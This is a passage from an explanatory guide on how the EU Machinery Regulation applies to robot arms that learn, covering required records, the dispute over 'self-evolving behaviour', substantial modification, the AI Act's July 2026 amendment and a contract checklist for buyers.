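From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require manufacturers that put a new robot arm on the EU market to make it keep some of the records an investigator needs after an alarm. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and covers most factory and warehouse robots. The records are meant for safety authorities, so an operator who wants to know why an arm has started crushing bottles will have to secure much of the evidence through the purchase contract.

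Anyone buying a robot around that date should check which law it was built for. Dealers can still sell arms that the manufacturer placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January, so an arm delivered in March 2027 may have none of the new functions. Buyers can find out which law applies from the declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for meeting the rules.

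### What the robot has to record

Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements, and its section 1.1.9 covers protection against accidental or intentional corruption. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements. The robot must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration.

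The evidence covers both authorised and unauthorised interventions, so the robot doesn't have to distinguish them. If a technician or an intruder changes the grip force, the change should leave a trace, and the operator can then look for a matching approval.

The required list of software covers less than a full manifest. Suppose the example warehouse arm works behind a fence and has a separate safety controller. The manufacturer could reasonably argue that only the safety software is necessary for safe operation. The arm would then display "safety software 2.0" both before and after its policy changed from version 117 to 118. It could start crushing bottles after that change and still meet the requirement in full.

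Under Section 1.2.1, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the robot's learning phase. Annex III counts everyone who installs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine as an operator, so the ban also applies to a visiting technician.

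The Regulation therefore allows learning within bounds. For example, an arm may learn to grasp bottles lower down, but not to exceed a speed cap that protects people. The simplest way to comply is probably to keep the cap in a separate controller that the training program can't write to. It would be much harder to show that several billion changing weights will never produce a hazardous movement.

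The same section requires two kinds of record:

| Record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Those with "self-evolving behaviour" | One year after collection |

If a manufacturer uploads new safety software on 1 March 2027, the log has to cover it until 1 March 2032. If, on the same day, a learning system fails to stop the arm when it should, the data on that decision may be gone after 1 March 2028. A lawsuit or a slow investigation can easily take longer than a year.

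Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe.

Manufacturers had asked for more time to meet the requirements on corruption and control systems. The European Commission foresaw no delay, according to its draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). EN 50742, a technical standard to help manufacturers comply, was due in October 2026.

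### Who may see the records

The five-year log and the one-year data exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity at the reasoned request of a competent national authority, typically the public body that enforces machine safety in a member state. Neither provision gives the operator a right to read the records, and a manufacturer could cite the word "exclusively" to refuse access. Other laws, such as the EU's Data Act, may give an operator access to some of the data a robot generates, but a contract clause is easier to rely on in a dispute.

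The information about installed safety software has no such restriction. Annex III also requires manufacturers to make the safety functions testable by users where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed. They must also describe the test procedures where appropriate. These procedures are a good start for the safety part of a probe set, and a buyer can ask to see them before signing.

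### Robots outside the Regulation

Many robots in homes and on roads fall outside these rules. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment apply to them, so the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner normally can't rely on it. It also excludes cars and lorries covered by the EU's approval rules for road vehicles, but not machinery mounted on them. If no specific EU vehicle law covers a delivery robot, the Regulation applies to it, except for risks from travelling on public roads.

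Garden robots are harder to classify. The Commission's machinery group deals with safety standards for ride-on lawnmowers, which suggests that a robot mower such as Yarbo's counts as machinery rather than a household appliance. Machines built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories are exempt, and this exemption probably covers many of the robots in published experiments.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

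The Regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it. Intertek (2025), a product-testing company, reports considerable debate among AI practitioners and lawyers over whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in service or also models that were trained before delivery and have been frozen since. Intertek argues that it covers far more than many technologists would assume.

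The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen policy doesn't evolve, and two copies of it on identical computers will still be identical in five years. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the beginning of the law, also support this reading. In them, the European Union describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions" and asks manufacturers to assess risks from an "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour during its lifecycle. That wording is hard to apply to a product that stopped evolving before it was sold.

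The broad reading takes "self-evolving" to describe behaviour that came about through training, and it makes little difference whether training stopped before delivery. This reading is based on the reason for having stricter rules. One ground for putting a type of machine in the strictest category is that the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. A frozen neural network raises the same difficulty, because its rules were learned rather than written by a person, and nobody can read them in its weights.

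The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, although the broad one seems to reflect the danger more accurately. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading risks an authority or a court disagreeing.

#### What depends on the answer

The strictest category includes safety components and built-in systems that have self-evolving behaviour, use machine learning and ensure a safety function. Their manufacturer can't declare compliance alone and must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess it.

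Suppose a camera system recognises people and stops the robot arm when someone comes too close. If the system retrains itself every night, it belongs in the strictest category on either reading. If it is frozen and built into the arm, the broad reading requires a notified body and a year of decision data, while the narrow reading by itself requires neither.

The difference may be smaller in practice if a company sells the same frozen system separately. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and manufacturers of devices on that list can assess their own products only if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. At the Commission's April meeting, participants worried that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements for AI. Until standards cover them fully, the manufacturer may still need a notified body to assess the system.

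A VLA that packs boxes falls into the strictest category only if it ensures a safety function, not merely because it learns. On most arms, a separate safety controller ensures the safety function instead. When a notified body is involved, it assesses only the built-in learning system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A certificate for the camera system therefore doesn't show how well the arm handles bottles.

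#### The Commission's guide

The European Commission is preparing a guide that could settle the matter in practice. IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, reports in its regularly updated *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that four draft chapters of the Commission's guide appeared on 19 October 2026, and that the Commission's expert group endorsed them on 5 November as a temporary and partial publication. One of the chapters explains the rules on corruption and the five-year log.

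The chapter on AI safety functions is not among them. In October, the editorial group had not fully agreed on a draft. The complete guide is due before the end of 2026, but the Regulation may well start to apply while the meaning of "self-evolving" is still unsettled.

The Commission confirmed in April that the guide will not be binding, even when finished. At the same meeting, member states pointed out during a discussion of seat belts that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer in writing which reading of that text it used and why. The buyer can also learn from the answer whether the manufacturer has considered the question.

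### When a change turns the operator into the manufacturer

An operator who changes a robot can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This happens after a substantial modification, which has to meet all of these conditions:

- Someone changes the machine physically or digitally after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
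- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Some invented changes to the warehouse arm show how the conditions work together:

| Change | Planned by the manufacturer? | Effect on safety | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly training within limits that the manufacturer assessed | Yes | Within the assessed risk | No |
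| The warehouse retrains the policy to grip bottles lower | No | None | No |
| The warehouse lets the arm reach further, and a new line on the floor is enough protection | No | Slightly higher risk | No |
| The warehouse doubles the speed cap and has to connect a light barrier to the safety controller | No | Much higher risk | Yes |

In the last case, the warehouse has to carry out a new conformity assessment and declare, on its own responsibility, that the modified arm complies. It doesn't have to repeat tests on machines in the same installation that the change doesn't affect. Ordinary repairs, such as fitting new gripper pads, don't require a new assessment as long as the machine still meets the requirements. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt from the manufacturer's duties.

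The law treats a planned change differently because the manufacturer should already have assessed its risks, and a second assessment would add little. That first assessment has to cover software updates the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale, and hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour evolves in the intended way.

This reasoning depends on how specific the plan is. An assessor can examine a statement such as "training may alter the grasp position by up to five centimetres, at unchanged speed and force", but "the policy may improve with use" could describe almost any change. The manufacturer keeps its technical documentation for the authorities, so the buyer may never see the plan unless the contract requires the manufacturer to share it.

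The rule is hard to apply to changes that nobody decided on. Suppose approved learning takes the arm outside the assessed limits, and it now needs an extra guard. The duties fall on the person who "carries out" the modification. That could be the manufacturer that wrote the training program or the warehouse that left it running, and the Regulation doesn't make clear which. A contract can at least set out who pays for the new assessment and who has to stop the robot in the meantime.

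### The AI Act after July 2026

Before July 2026, manufacturers of robots with an AI safety component expected to have to follow both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. The EU amended the AI Act that month to avoid overlap, and the amendment took effect on 27 July. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as now the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. In principle, one assessment should be enough.

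Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI systems in machinery, including the rule for classifying a system as high-risk and one on testing in real conditions. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, logs and monitoring after the sale. For about a year and a half, therefore, a new robot will have to meet the Regulation's present requirements but not yet the more detailed ones for AI.

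Under the AI Act, a change to a system that goes on learning after the sale doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, included it in the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This rule no longer applies directly to machinery, and it isn't among the provisions that the Commission has been told to carry over, so robots in factories depend on the Machinery Regulation's shorter wording about foreseen or planned changes. The AI Act's rule remains relevant to products such as medical devices, for which the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028.

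#### Where routine retraining ends

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the European research centre CERRE, examines how to distinguish a routine update from a substantial one. It came out before the amendment became law, but its questions apply equally to robots.

CERRE points out that the provider chooses how broad the initial assessment is. A broad one covers more later changes, so fewer of them trigger a new assessment. That saves everybody work, but an operator may receive a very different policy under the original approval.

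CERRE suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't count, and sort changes by where they occur. Retraining changes the model, a new tool or instruction changes the system around it, a looser safety threshold changes the safeguards, and a new supervision arrangement changes the organisation. An operator can use the same categories to ask what an update changed, since a manufacturer who says "we only changed the settings" may have changed a safety threshold.

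One of CERRE's examples shows how an approved change to one system can cause problems in another. A hospital uses a program that estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program monitors patients afterwards and sets its alarm threshold from that estimate. The provider of the first program recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the monitoring program was tested with the old estimates, so it may now miss patients it would have caught before, even though nobody has changed it and neither provider has made a substantial modification.

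Robots made of parts from several suppliers have the same weakness. A camera supplier might improve the program that estimates how heavy a box is, while another company's policy still adjusts its grip to the old estimates. Both suppliers could truthfully report that they had followed their plans. One company has to be responsible for testing the combination, and the purchase contract is a good place to name it.

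### How vehicles and medical devices are treated

UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to new road vehicles, focuses on how software is updated. A car manufacturer needs a certified system for managing software updates and must check whether each one affects anything the authorities approved. The approved software has an identification number that an inspector can read from the vehicle. Before an update, the owner is told what it is for and what it changes. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

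These rules suit software released in separate versions. They are harder to apply to a policy that changes every five minutes, because nobody could send or read a useful notice for each version.

The US Food and Drug Administration's advance change plans (see the discussion of approvals) suit repeated retraining better than the Machinery Regulation does. The important difference is that the agency examines the plan, whereas many machinery manufacturers assess their own planned changes. A large robot buyer can't replace a regulator, but it can have an independent engineer read the manufacturer's change plan before it signs the contract, and it can demand the kind of notice that car owners get.

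### What to obtain before buying

Small buyers may not be able to get everything on this list. They should insist most on a way to switch learning off and a tested way to restore an earlier version. An operator can compute some hashes and record dropped boxes itself, but it can't add an off switch to the manufacturer's training program or sign an earlier version so that the robot will accept it.

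1. A written list of everything that can learn or change between updates, with the limits that the manufacturer assessed for each item. It should also state whether the manufacturer considers the robot to have self-evolving behaviour.

2. A way for the operator to switch learning off, with an explanation of what happens next. The robot might keep its latest weights or return to the delivered ones, and it might still send recordings to train other customers' robots. The buyer should also find out whether the warranty and security updates continue.

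3. A signed manifest for the delivered robot and for every later version, since the list of safety software that the law requires may be much shorter.

4. Notice of updates, for example ten working days in advance, with a description of what changes and which skills the manufacturer tested. The clause should cover policies that run in the cloud. It should also let the operator postpone an update, except for urgent security fixes. If versions change too fast for individual notices, the operator needs advance notice of any change to the learning limits instead.

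5. Access to logs of software changes, remote connections and safety stops, in a format that the operator can read without the manufacturer's help. A separate copy for the operator avoids an argument about records that exist exclusively for the authorities. The contract should set a period for keeping them, preferably longer than one year, and provide for a handover if the manufacturer closes its service.

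6. The approved values for attestation, together with the robot's signed reports and event logs, so that the operator or an independent company can check them. New values have to arrive before the update they belong to. If the robot has no suitable hardware, the manufacturer should explain in writing how else the operator can verify what is running.

7. A way back to an earlier version that the manufacturer has demonstrated on the buyer's own robot. The demonstration belongs in the acceptance tests and should start from a newer version that has already saved maps and corrections. The contract should state how long the manufacturer keeps old versions, who has to approve a rollback, and how quickly that person can be reached on a Sunday.
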